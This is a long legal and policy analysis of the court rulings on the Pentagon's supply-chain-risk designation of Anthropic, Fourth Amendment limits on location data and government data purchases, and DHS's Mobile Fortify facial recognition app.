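### The claim that failed, and the remedy

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products. She wrote that exceeding a statute is not automatically a constitutional violation, and that Anthropic had cited the relevant procurement statutes only in passing. She did find the order unlawful as retaliation. A future president who told agencies to drop an AI supplier without mentioning its politics would be in a much stronger legal position.

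She also ruled against Anthropic on some claims about particular agencies, such as NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had taken only interim steps.

Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's order, and issued a permanent injunction that stops agencies from carrying out the president's directive. Trump was not a defendant. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay because it had been subject to her March order for five months without identifying any harm. Anthropic can compete for federal work again, but the Pentagon can still stop using Claude by ordinary, lawful means.

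### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

The appeals judges had indicated their leanings at a hearing in May. Katsas asked the lawyers to set aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the fear of a kill switch, saying the Pentagon still had a model that was "unpredictable", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, focused more on trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

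Katsas wrote the September ruling, and Rao joined it. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by Section 4713, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on the AI news site Bot Mutiny that quotes the opinion at length.

The majority's reasoning depends on the verb "manipulate" in Section 4713, which covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic trains each version of Claude, so it shapes what Claude will and won't do. The judges were willing to assume that the company had good intentions in doing this, but they held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

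Anthropic had stressed that it cannot access or change a deployed model. In the majority's view, this didn't help Anthropic's case because the Pentagon has to keep replacing its models and can't rely on ones "trapped in amber". Each replacement would give Anthropic another chance to build in its own preferences.

This reading of the text is defensible, since Congress required an adversary in the 2011 statute and left the word out in 2018. But it is broad enough to cover every AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and so manipulate their products in this sense. If OpenAI controls its safety filters on the Pentagon's system, as it says it does, it would fit the definition more easily than Anthropic did. A definition that fits the whole industry does little to limit which companies the secretary can exclude.

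On alternatives, the court accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over checking every contractor's use of Claude.

### Notice and speech, decided the other way

Anthropic argued that Hegseth had used one sentence about urgency to justify skipping the advance notice that Section 4713 requires. The majority held that any error was harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider. The judges saw no sign that Anthropic's objections would have succeeded earlier. They also held that the need to act quickly made the lack of advance notice constitutional.

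This is the weakest part of the ruling. Hegseth's public post in February ended with "This decision is final", so a letter in May was unlikely to change his mind. Notice is meant to reach an official before he commits himself. Urgency is also hard to believe, because Hegseth was requiring Anthropic to keep supplying Claude to the Pentagon for up to six months.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In its view, the Pentagon acted because of "the company's refusal to assent to a contract term" that the department considered essential.

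### Henderson's dissent

Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, thought "manipulate" covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the verbs around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what its limits were. In her view, Congress did not write the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

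She also said that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk, though the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's otherwise useful case summary wrongly reports that she thought it did.

### How both rulings can stand

| | District court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
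|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by anyone, whatever the motive |
| Why Hegseth acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional, and did harm | Constitutional, and any breach of the statute did no harm |
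| Result | Designation set aside, along with the bans on agencies and contractors | Designation stays |

According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government had argued in early September that the two designations were "distinct agency actions". The D.C. Circuit agreed, saying it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252 but that they did not control a case under the broader one.

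Claude remains excluded from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Other agencies may use it, and defense contractors may use it for work unrelated to the military. However, Lin's ruling cites April news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, while the Section 4713 designation was in effect.

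The courts contradict each other about why Hegseth acted. Looking at the same memo and the same angry post, Lin saw retaliation and the D.C. Circuit saw a failed negotiation. They differ partly because they counted different things as speech. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for supporting more regulation of AI, and the answer to that is easily no. Lin asked whether the Pentagon had punished the company for airing this dispute in public, and on that question the memo is damaging to the Pentagon's case.

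Lin's argument is much stronger on the wider measures. A refusal to sign a Pentagon contract can't explain why the housing finance regulator had to give up Claude. The majority's argument is stronger on the Pentagon's own systems, because a supplier's refusal to accept a customer's terms is an ordinary reason to end the relationship. But Michael had written that the press coverage increased the risk, so it is hard to believe that speech played no part even there.

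### Rehearing and the other appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that an American company has received less process than alleged foreign terrorist organizations get. It also argues that the majority ignored the Pentagon's own statements about why it acted and wrongly excused the lack of notice.

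Full courts seldom rehear panel decisions, but this request has better prospects than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that sided with the executive, and expects the full court will probably take this one. The petition also relies on the court's own precedents on notice, which the Hesai ruling reaffirmed just weeks earlier. As of early December, the request appeared to be still pending.

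The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2. It did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed the August ruling. According to WIRED, as cited by Bot Mutiny, both rulings could face years of appeals.

### What neither court decided

Neither court ruled on whether the military may lawfully let an AI system choose whom to kill or use one to monitor Americans in bulk. They did not have to, because Anthropic was challenging its designation as a supply chain risk, and its case would have been the same if it had insisted on a different limit on the military's use of its AI.

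The silence matters because the dispute was over the phrase "all lawful uses". The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could treat the phrase as essential, and did not need to decide what it permits. Lin held that Amodei had a right to argue that surveillance law is outdated, but did not decide whether he was correct. An American who thinks the government has used AI to spy on them would have to bring a separate case, probably under the Fourth Amendment.

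### Deference, and exclusion as a bargaining tool

Courts have a good case for deferring to the Pentagon. Judges can't test whether a language model will behave as intended in combat, and if they wrongly force the Pentagon to keep one, soldiers may die. Unlike a truck maker, the supplier also keeps influence after the sale, since its next model will reflect whatever the company has decided in the meantime.

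Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He accepts that courts can still review government actions taken for national security, and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed the only outside brief for the government on the D.C. Circuit's docket. Briefs for Anthropic came from 149 former judges, former secretaries of the military services and former defense secretary Leon Panetta, among others. The number of briefs doesn't settle the legal question, but Panetta's experience makes it hard to argue that he doesn't understand the Pentagon's needs.

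The uncertainty is real, but the government presented little evidence about it. In Lin's court, the government never showed that the Pentagon's tests of each new Claude model would miss a hidden change, and it reported no sign of tampering from its audit of the software already in use.

There is much better evidence that Hegseth used the label to bargain. He had threatened to apply it if Anthropic missed a deadline to sign, and Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Officials who truly believed that a company might sabotage their software would not have done that. The D.C. Circuit's explanation doesn't remove the worry, because excluding a company for refusing a contract term would still look like a bargaining tactic to that company.

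The government's best reply is that ending its own contract would not have stopped suppliers such as Palantir from building Claude into their products. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to exclude risky subcontractors, and that nothing in the record explained why those methods would fail. Lawfare likewise argues that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor".

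The designation harms Anthropic beyond its legal restrictions. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in fear or confusion before the March injunction, and Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling does not require this, but a cautious contractor may well do it. Other AI companies can see how much business they could lose by keeping a limit that the Pentagon dislikes.

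Courts could sensibly let the Pentagon decide what to buy with little second-guessing, but make it prove its case before it calls an American company a security threat. Lin's ruling roughly followed this division. The D.C. Circuit majority treated the designation as a purchasing decision, which I suspect is why it read the statute so broadly.

### The five questions for the court rulings

The judges who wrote the two rulings were appointed by presidents with the Senate's consent, Lin by Biden and Katsas and Rao by Trump. Congress wrote the two statutes long before anyone argued over a language model's usage policy.

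The opinions are public, and the government filed its entire record for the Section 3252 designation on the public docket, including Michael's memo and his emails with Amodei. That is more disclosure than for any interim rule in the earlier cases, but the public still learned very little about what the military did with Claude.

If an agency revived Trump's ban, Anthropic could ask Lin to enforce the injunction, and officials who defied it would risk contempt of court. That is a far stronger remedy than a usage policy offers, but it belongs to Anthropic. The people whom Anthropic's two limits might have protected were not parties to either case and gained no rights from them.

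The full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress could change the September ruling, and Hegseth could lift the designation. The D.C. Circuit took six and a half months to decide even on an expedited schedule, and the Pentagon was free to sign up Anthropic's competitors during that time.

Anthropic's loss in the D.C. Circuit affects more companies than its win before Judge Lin, whose ruling binds only the parties to that case. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under Section 4713, so its reading of "manipulate" applies to any company that contests an exclusion under that statute, until a higher authority changes it.

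## Location data: the warrant rule and the purchase of records

Neither court in the Anthropic cases decided whether the government may use AI to monitor Americans in bulk, and no statute settles the question. The closest thing to an answer comes from the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, which judges apply case by case. The most important recent cases concern phone location records. Courts have made it much harder for police to demand these records without a warrant, but agencies still can and do buy similar records.

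To get a warrant, police must persuade a judge or magistrate that they have probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and must specify what they are looking for. They generally need a warrant only for a "search". Since 1967, the Supreme Court has held that the government conducts a search when it intrudes on something that a person tries to keep private and that society accepts as private.

### Records held by a company

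Under the third-party doctrine, people who hand information to a company generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for it. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his canceled checks and deposit slips. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same about the numbers a person dials on a landline. The Court reasoned that the customers had volunteered the information and taken the risk that the company would pass it on.

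The doctrine is a large part of why bulk surveillance can be lawful. If collecting one person's bank records isn't a search, neither is collecting a million people's. This matters far more now than in the 1970s, because almost everything people do with a phone leaves a record with some company.

The Supreme Court first refused to extend the third-party doctrine to phone location in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies had ordered a wireless carrier to hand over seven days of records on a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. His phone created a record whenever it connected to a cell site, about 101 times a day, and each record placed him within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

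The Court held that this was a search. People carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, and the records let police trace the past movements of anyone, including people they had no reason to suspect when the records were made. The Court also thought that nobody "shares" their location with a phone company in the ordinary sense, since modern life is hardly possible without a phone.

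*Carpenter* had limits that matter for AI surveillance. The Court left open whether police could take less than seven days of records without a warrant. It left in place its older rulings on bank records and dialed numbers, and it did not address ordinary security cameras or collection for national security. Intelligence agencies could therefore argue that the decision barely applied to them.

### Chatrie and the two-hour search

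Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court considered shorter periods of location data in *Chatrie v. United States*, hearing argument on April 27, 2026 and ruling on June 29. It held that police conduct a search when they acquire someone's phone location records from a technology company, even if the records cover only two hours.

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but witnesses and security footage indicated that he had been on his phone. They got a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were near a place at a given time. Google searched its Location History records for an hour around the robbery, within 150 meters of the building, and gave the police records for 19 phones without their users' names. The officers picked nine and received two hours of movements for each, including those outside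 the 150-meter radius. Then they asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

Location History was far more precise than the records in *Carpenter*. It logged a phone's location about every two minutes, to within 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on.

Government lawyers argued that two hours of movements reveal little about a person's life. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic is private, and that officers with a record of everything could choose exactly which two hours to examine. The government had also conceded that tracking a person into a private home would "probably" be a search, even for two hours. That concession badly weakened its case, because officers can't know whether a phone went into a home until they have looked.

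The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, which only about a third of Google account holders had done. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and often warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not mention in those prompts how often it would record users' locations or that police might get the data.

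Six justices sided with Chatrie, though one of them, Neil Gorsuch, would have relied on property rights and dropped the reasonable-expectations test. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Alito also thought the ruling would probably make no difference to Chatrie, and he has a point. The district judge had found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but refused to exclude the evidence, because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Supreme Court left the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, to decide whether the evidence should be excluded and whether the warrant was specific enough.

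Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer such warrants. Google's engineering decision therefore protected those users about a year before the Court did.

Lower courts have had only five months to work out how far *Chatrie* reaches. The law firm ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) stresses how much the justices left for them to decide. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) contrasts the few hours of data at issue in *Chatrie* with the days or months that *Carpenter* covered. Kagan compared Location History to emails, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. Courts might eventually extend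 that reasoning to protect other records, such as web browsing, but *Miller* still governs bank records.

### Planes and license plate cameras

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the police got their records from a company. Courts have had more difficulty with cases in which a city collects the data itself by watching public places.

In 2020 a contractor for Baltimore's police flew camera planes that photographed about 90 percent of the city once a second, for up to 12 hours a day. Each person was a dot too small to recognize, but analysts could follow a dot to and from a crime scene. In June 2021 the full Fourth Circuit ruled in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* that using this data without a warrant was unconstitutional. The planes didn't fly at night, so the tracks broke off every evening, but the majority reasoned that police could connect them and identify the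 people by combining the images with other information they held.

That reasoning is the most useful part of the case for thinking about AI, because the judges considered both what the images showed and what the police could infer from them. But the court split eight to seven, and its rulings bind only federal courts in five states.

License plate cameras photograph every passing car and store the plate, place and time. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), Massachusetts' highest court considered four of them on the two bridges to Cape Cod. It held that their use was not a search, but warned that enough cameras in enough places would amount to one.

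Norfolk, Virginia, has more than 170 license plate reader cameras. Two residents sued the city, and court filings showed that the cameras had logged one of them, Lee Schmidt, 526 times in about four and a half months. That is roughly four times a day, compared with 101 location points a day for Carpenter's phone. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for the city, finding that its network did not yet capture the whole of a driver's movements.

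*Chatrie*, decided five months later, gives each side an argument. Kagan wrote that the Fourth Amendment has never started to apply only once an intrusion "goes too far", which makes it awkward for a judge to wait until a city has installed enough cameras. But she also distinguished phone records from an old case about following a car, partly because the car stayed on public roads, and plate cameras record only public roads. A court that reads her opinion narrowly will probably side with the cities. Counting cameras also has a practical problem, because Norfolk's network could be lawful this year and unlawful after the city adds more, and no police chief would know which camera had made it unlawful.

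### How buying avoids the warrant

Phone apps collect location data for maps, weather or advertising, and many pass it to data brokers, companies that collect and resell information about people. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process. It doesn't apply to most brokers, so an agency can get from a broker the kind of record that a phone company couldn't hand over without legal process.

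The agencies' lawyers decided that *Carpenter* did not bar them from buying location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, told Congress in January 2021 that it did not read the case as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes. According to Biometric Update, the agency had approved searches of US phone locations only five times in the previous two and a half years. No court checked the agency's reasons for these searches.

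A report for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, described *Carpenter* as covering law enforcement's acquisition of one person's location information from communications providers. Much of that description is out of date after *Chatrie*, in which the police searched for everyone near a building and the records came from an app service. The intelligence agencies may still be able to argue that the rule covers only law enforcement.

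EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023) summarizes the same advisers' findings that the intelligence agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting or what they were doing with it, and had no common position on what *Carpenter* required. EPIC, a privacy group, had to file a Freedom of Information Act request to get the advisers' report.

### The intelligence agencies' framework

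ODNI responded by releasing a policy framework on May 8, 2024 (ODNI, 2024). It later replaced that text with a binding memorandum numbered 504 (01), *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (ODNI, 2024). An amendment followed in February 2025.

The memorandum sets general principles for all commercial data and stricter steps for "sensitive" data. Purchased data is sensitive if an agency expects it to contain a substantial volume of information identifying Americans. It is also sensitive if it contains more than a trivial amount about topics such as religion, health or political opinions, or about activities that reveal a person's "pattern of life". A year of phone location records would clearly qualify.

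Before buying sensitive data, an agency must establish a mission need and legal authority. It must assess where the data came from, how reliable it is and whether filtered or anonymized data would be enough. It then decides whether the value "likely outweighs" the remaining risks. The head of the agency or a delegated senior official must approve the purchase, and the agency must document its analysis. In an emergency, the agency can buy the data first and complete these steps promptly afterward.

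These duties would have caught the sort of ignorance that the advisers found. But the framework doesn't put any type of data off limits, including location and web browsing, as EPIC's *ODNI Releases Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) pointed out about the first version. Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community’s Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* says the special rules apply to data that the agencies themselves deem sensitive. The memorandum also forbids using commercial data to act against people based "solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights, which an official with any second reason could get around.

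The framework still appears to be in force. ODNI restated it in September 2026, and the U.S. Intelligence Community's page *Commercially Available Information* presents it as current policy. A U.S. Space Force memorandum (2026) made compliance mandatory for the service's personnel. The policy tracker entry *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* (2026), last checked on September 9, cautions that its editors had not confirmed that every agency had carried out the rules.

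### Who buys now

The intelligence agencies acknowledge buying commercial data. ODNI declassified its first report on these purchases on September 15, 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, calls the report short, but it includes statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy and describes some of the uses and spending. In May 2025, The Intercept (2025) reported on contract documents for a single portal through which spy agencies could obtain commercial data. The portal was a response to the number of brokers and the volume of data they were selling.

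The FBI also buys location data, its director, Kash Patel, confirmed to the Senate Intelligence Committee on March 18, 2026. When Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked him to commit to not buying Americans' location data, Patel answered that the bureau "uses all tools", FedScoop (2026) reported. Patel also said the purchases were consistent with the Constitution and the 1986 privacy act and had produced valuable intelligence. Uren (2026), a security columnist, thinks the testimony made the risk of abuse, which had been mostly theoretical, feel more immediate.

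Immigration agencies have bought location data for years. Records obtained by the ACLU show that the broker Venntel offered tools to find every device in a chosen area. Google did the same for the police in *Chatrie*, but Venntel's searches involved no magistrate. Customs and Border Protection used Venntel's data to watch "travel patterns". The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* lists insurance claims, medical bills and airline passenger records among the other data federal agents can buy. In June 2026, a congressional announcement reported that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had decided to end a contract for Webloc, a location tool based on advertising data.

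The framework covers the FBI's intelligence work but not immigration agents or ordinary criminal investigators. Sherman complains that federal law enforcement agencies publish nothing like ODNI's report.

### Ten thousand phones for a year

Suppose an agency wants a year of location records for 10,000 phones in one city. At 100 points per phone per day, close to the rate in *Carpenter*, the set would contain 365 million points. Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026) cites German reporters who showed how easily anyone could obtain a set about ten times as large on the market, with 3.6 billion points covering millions of people.

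| | Compelling a company to hand over the records | Buying them under the intelligence framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge or magistrate | The agency's head or a senior delegate |
| What the agency must show | Probable cause, and a specific description of the data | A mission need that likely outweighs the risks |
| Limit on how many people | The warrant has to justify its scope | None, though the agency must limit sensitive data where feasible |
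| Who can challenge it | A defendant, if prosecutors bring charges | Officials inside the government, and Congress |

Police who tried to compel these records after *Chatrie* would almost certainly fail. The warrant in that case covered 19 phones for an hour, and judges still disagreed about whether it was too broad. No magistrate could find probable cause to track 10,000 people for a year because one of them might commit a crime. A spy agency seeking the records for foreign intelligence would usually need a FISA court order instead.

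To buy the records, the agency needs money and a signed analysis, while a police agency outside the framework needs only what its own department's policy requires.

The purchased file contains no names, but ordinary software can identify people in it, without a language model, by finding where each phone is overnight and matching the address to property records. According to Tsai, in *ODNI Report on Commercially Available Information*, the government's own advisers described re-identifying people in such data as often trivial and noted that it could identify everyone who attended a protest.

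An analyst who spent an hour on each phone would need about five working years to get through the file. A language model could turn each phone's coordinates into a list of visits, combine it with other purchased records such as medical bills, and write a page on each person, all in an afternoon. The analyst could then ask in plain English who had attended a rally and later visited a lawyer. Issues & Insights (2026), a conservative opinion site, calls the result mass behavioral profiling. Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a surveillance tool it could use against Americans.

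Some of those 10,000 pages would be wrong. A phone that stops for forty minutes at a building with a clinic and a tax office could belong to a patient, an accountant or a courier, and a model asked for a summary may well pick one of them. The framework directs agencies to assess the quality of the data they buy, but it sets no maximum error rate for the conclusions a model draws from that data. If buying the file wasn't a search, asking a model to analyze it probably isn't one either. The Baltimore ruling is the best precedent against that view.

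### The argument that anyone can buy it

The government's case for buying these records is better than its critics sometimes allow. Advertisers, banks and foreign spies can buy them, and ODNI lists foreign adversaries among the customers. A law that excluded only the agency trying to catch those spies would be odd. According to CBS News, the advisers whose report EPIC obtained found that commercial data has real intelligence value and warned about the consequences of losing access to some of it, but they also thought the data increasingly sensitive and wanted tighter policies. Warrants also fit intelligence work badly, because an analyst looking for an unknown foreign agent often has no particular crime to describe to a magistrate.

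There is also a legal argument for buying records, which is that a purchase from a willing seller doesn't force anyone to do anything. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective who bought magazines from a bookstore had not conducted a search, because the shop had offered them to the public.

The weakest point in this argument is the phrase "anyone can buy". The intelligence agencies' own definition of commercially available information includes data "for exclusive government use" that companies provide voluntarily or at an agency's request, which an ordinary customer couldn't buy. Even when the data is openly sold, an advertiser who learns that someone visits a mosque can send that person an advertisement, while an immigration agent or prosecutor has much more power over them.

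*When the Government Buys Sensitive Personal Data* (Tokson, 2023) argues that government purchases of location data likely violate the Fourth Amendment. The bookstore owned the magazines it sold, but the people tracked in a location file never agreed to sell that record to the police. The Supreme Court held in 1964 that a hotel clerk can't consent to a police search of a guest's room, and paying the clerk would hardly have changed that. *Chatrie* strengthens the argument, because Kagan wrote that people who use their phones in the normal way have not shared their information in a way that lets companies freely pass it to the government.

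Her opinion still leaves the government an opening. In one place she wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location records, and in another that they do so when they "acquire" them. An agency that buys records acquires them without demanding them. The Supreme Court has not decided a case about purchased data, so agency lawyers can still rely on whichever word supports their position.

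Tokson's side now has the better argument on police use of location records. A rule that requires a warrant for two hours of one man's movements but allows an agent to buy a year of everyone's makes little sense. His case is weaker for foreign intelligence, which *Carpenter* declined to address, and for records that reveal little, such as business addresses. Purchases by foreign spies are a reason to stop brokers from selling the data to anybody. Congress has considered narrower limits in bills such as the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would stop agencies from buying sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Freedom of the Press Foundation supports the act.

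### The five questions for warrants and purchases

Judges appointed by presidents with the Senate's consent wrote the warrant rule. The Director of National Intelligence, also a Senate-confirmed appointee, issued the framework for intelligence agencies' purchases. No common rule covers purchases by ordinary law enforcement, so each agency's lawyers and managers set their own.

*Chatrie* and the framework are public, but people whose records are in a purchased file will probably never know it. A defendant usually learns of a warrant because prosecutors have to use the evidence in court. The Baltimore activists could sue without being charged with anything because the city had announced its planes. ODNI's report gives totals to the public, which is much better than nothing, but no one can learn from totals whether an agency has looked at their records.

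A court can exclude evidence from an illegal search, but the good-faith exception often lets prosecutors use it anyway, as happened when Chatrie asked the district judge to exclude the Google data. Exclusion does not help the other 18 people whose phone data Google handed over, or anyone who is tracked and never charged. The framework relies on privacy officers, lawyers and auditors who work for the agencies buying the data, with Congress as a further check.

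Only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment can weaken the rule in *Chatrie*, although Congress can add protections. The framework is much easier to change. ODNI released it in May 2024 and had replaced and amended it by the following February, without a vote or a public hearing.

The Fourth Amendment binds every police force and federal agency in the country, but not data brokers. *Chatrie* protects phone location data that police obtain from a company, and leaves license plate cameras, bank records and the purchase of records to later cases. The framework covers purchases by the intelligence agencies, but not those by Immigration and Customs Enforcement, Customs and Border Protection or local police departments that subscribe to a broker's service.

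## Facial recognition and guidance that an agency can withdraw

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and writes its own rules on how their officers may use facial recognition. It adopted strict rules in September 2023 but had removed them from its website by the end of February 2025. Four months later, journalists reported that ICE officers had a phone app for identifying strangers by their faces.

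### The 2023 directive and its disappearance

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photo with stored photos and scores how alike they are. At an airport, it may only have to check that a traveler matches a passport. Identifying an unknown person from a database is much harder, because each additional photo adds another chance of finding a lookalike.

DHS Directive 026-11 covered both uses at every agency in the department. ID Tech Wire's *DHS Report Details Accuracy Rates in Federal Facial Recognition Programs* (2025) reports that it required DHS to test its systems for bias, let US citizens opt out except in law enforcement, and barred officers from taking enforcement action based on a match alone. The directive also forbade using the technology for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring", according to EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit that the privacy group and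 three individuals filed against DHS in July.

Unlike the opt-out, the rule about matches would have helped someone whom an immigration officer stopped on the street, because it required the officer to find evidence beyond the match.

The directive also made DHS publish evidence of how well its systems work. A January 2025 report reviewed eight uses of facial recognition and found that fully operational systems worked more than 99 percent of the time on average, according to HSToday's *Results of 2024 report on DHS's use of facial recognition*. The examples given were identity checks at airports and border crossings, where travelers stand still and look at the camera. The average is therefore weak evidence of how well the technology would work on a photo of someone sitting in a car.

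DHS removed the directive from its website between February 14 and 19, 2025. EPIC calls this a rescission and found that the old link led to an error message in July 2026. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* reports a DHS page about the directive marked as archived. These accounts are consistent if the broken link was to the directive itself and the archived page only described it. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* reports that staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, noticed the removal, but that DHS did not clarify the directive's status.

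The directive is probably no longer in force, though DHS has not publicly explained its withdrawal. Around the same time, the department archived a 2016 policy that had barred its mobile apps from collecting personal information unless it was directly needed for a mission.

### How Mobile Fortify works

CBP developed the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify, and ICE officers use it too. In an email leaked in June 2025, ICE told its officers to use it on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarizes an internal DHS privacy document that describes the steps involved.

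1. The officer photographs someone's face with a phone.
2. The app sends the photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which searches for a match.
3. If there is no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints. The app compares them with IDENT, the government's largest store of biometric records.

The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Documents from 2025 indicated that DHS might add information from commercial data brokers. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reported that people cannot refuse a scan and that DHS keeps the photos for 15 years, even if they match nobody or show a US citizen.

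A match means only that two faces look alike to the software. If the software wrongly matched one stranger in every million, a search through all 1.2 billion images would produce about 1,200 wrong matches, and every match would be wrong if the person had no photo on file. The software can show only the highest-scoring faces, but the top one may still be a lookalike. Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says* quotes WIRED's conclusion that the app does not verify anyone's identity.

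In at least one documented failure, the app misidentified the same woman twice, according to a 404 Media report linked by Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group. In what is probably the same case, an agent testified that he "didn't know" which result was correct. Agents detained her anyway, citing the "possible match", that she spoke Spanish and the people she was with. The details of the testimony and detention come from a secondhand summary, The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent*, so they need some caution.

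One case does not establish an error rate for Mobile Fortify, which Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit has been used more than 100,000 times. But the officers who make the mistakes are also best placed to count them. According to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*, DHS deployed the app while it was still in beta testing.

In a November 2025 letter, EPIC (2025) and other groups wrote that ICE agents are apparently allowed to treat a match as proof of immigration status even when other evidence contradicts it. If so, ICE now allows what the 2023 directive prohibited. WIRED, as quoted by Techdirt, reported that DHS approved the app in May 2025 after dismantling centralized privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on facial recognition.

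### From immigrants to protesters and local police

The app became prominent during Operation Metro Surge, the immigration crackdown in Minnesota that began around December 2025. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) write in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that the app was integral to the operation and extended its reach to citizens as well as immigrants.

Nicole Cleland, one of EPIC's fellow plaintiffs, is a citizen who followed agents' cars in a Minneapolis suburb on January 10, 2026. She alleges that a Border Patrol agent got out, addressed her by name and told her he had facial recognition. Three days later, DHS revoked her membership in Global Entry, its fast-track program for travelers, without giving a reason. Her account suggests that officers were identifying people who were only watching them, though the agent might have got her name from her license plate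 rather than the app.

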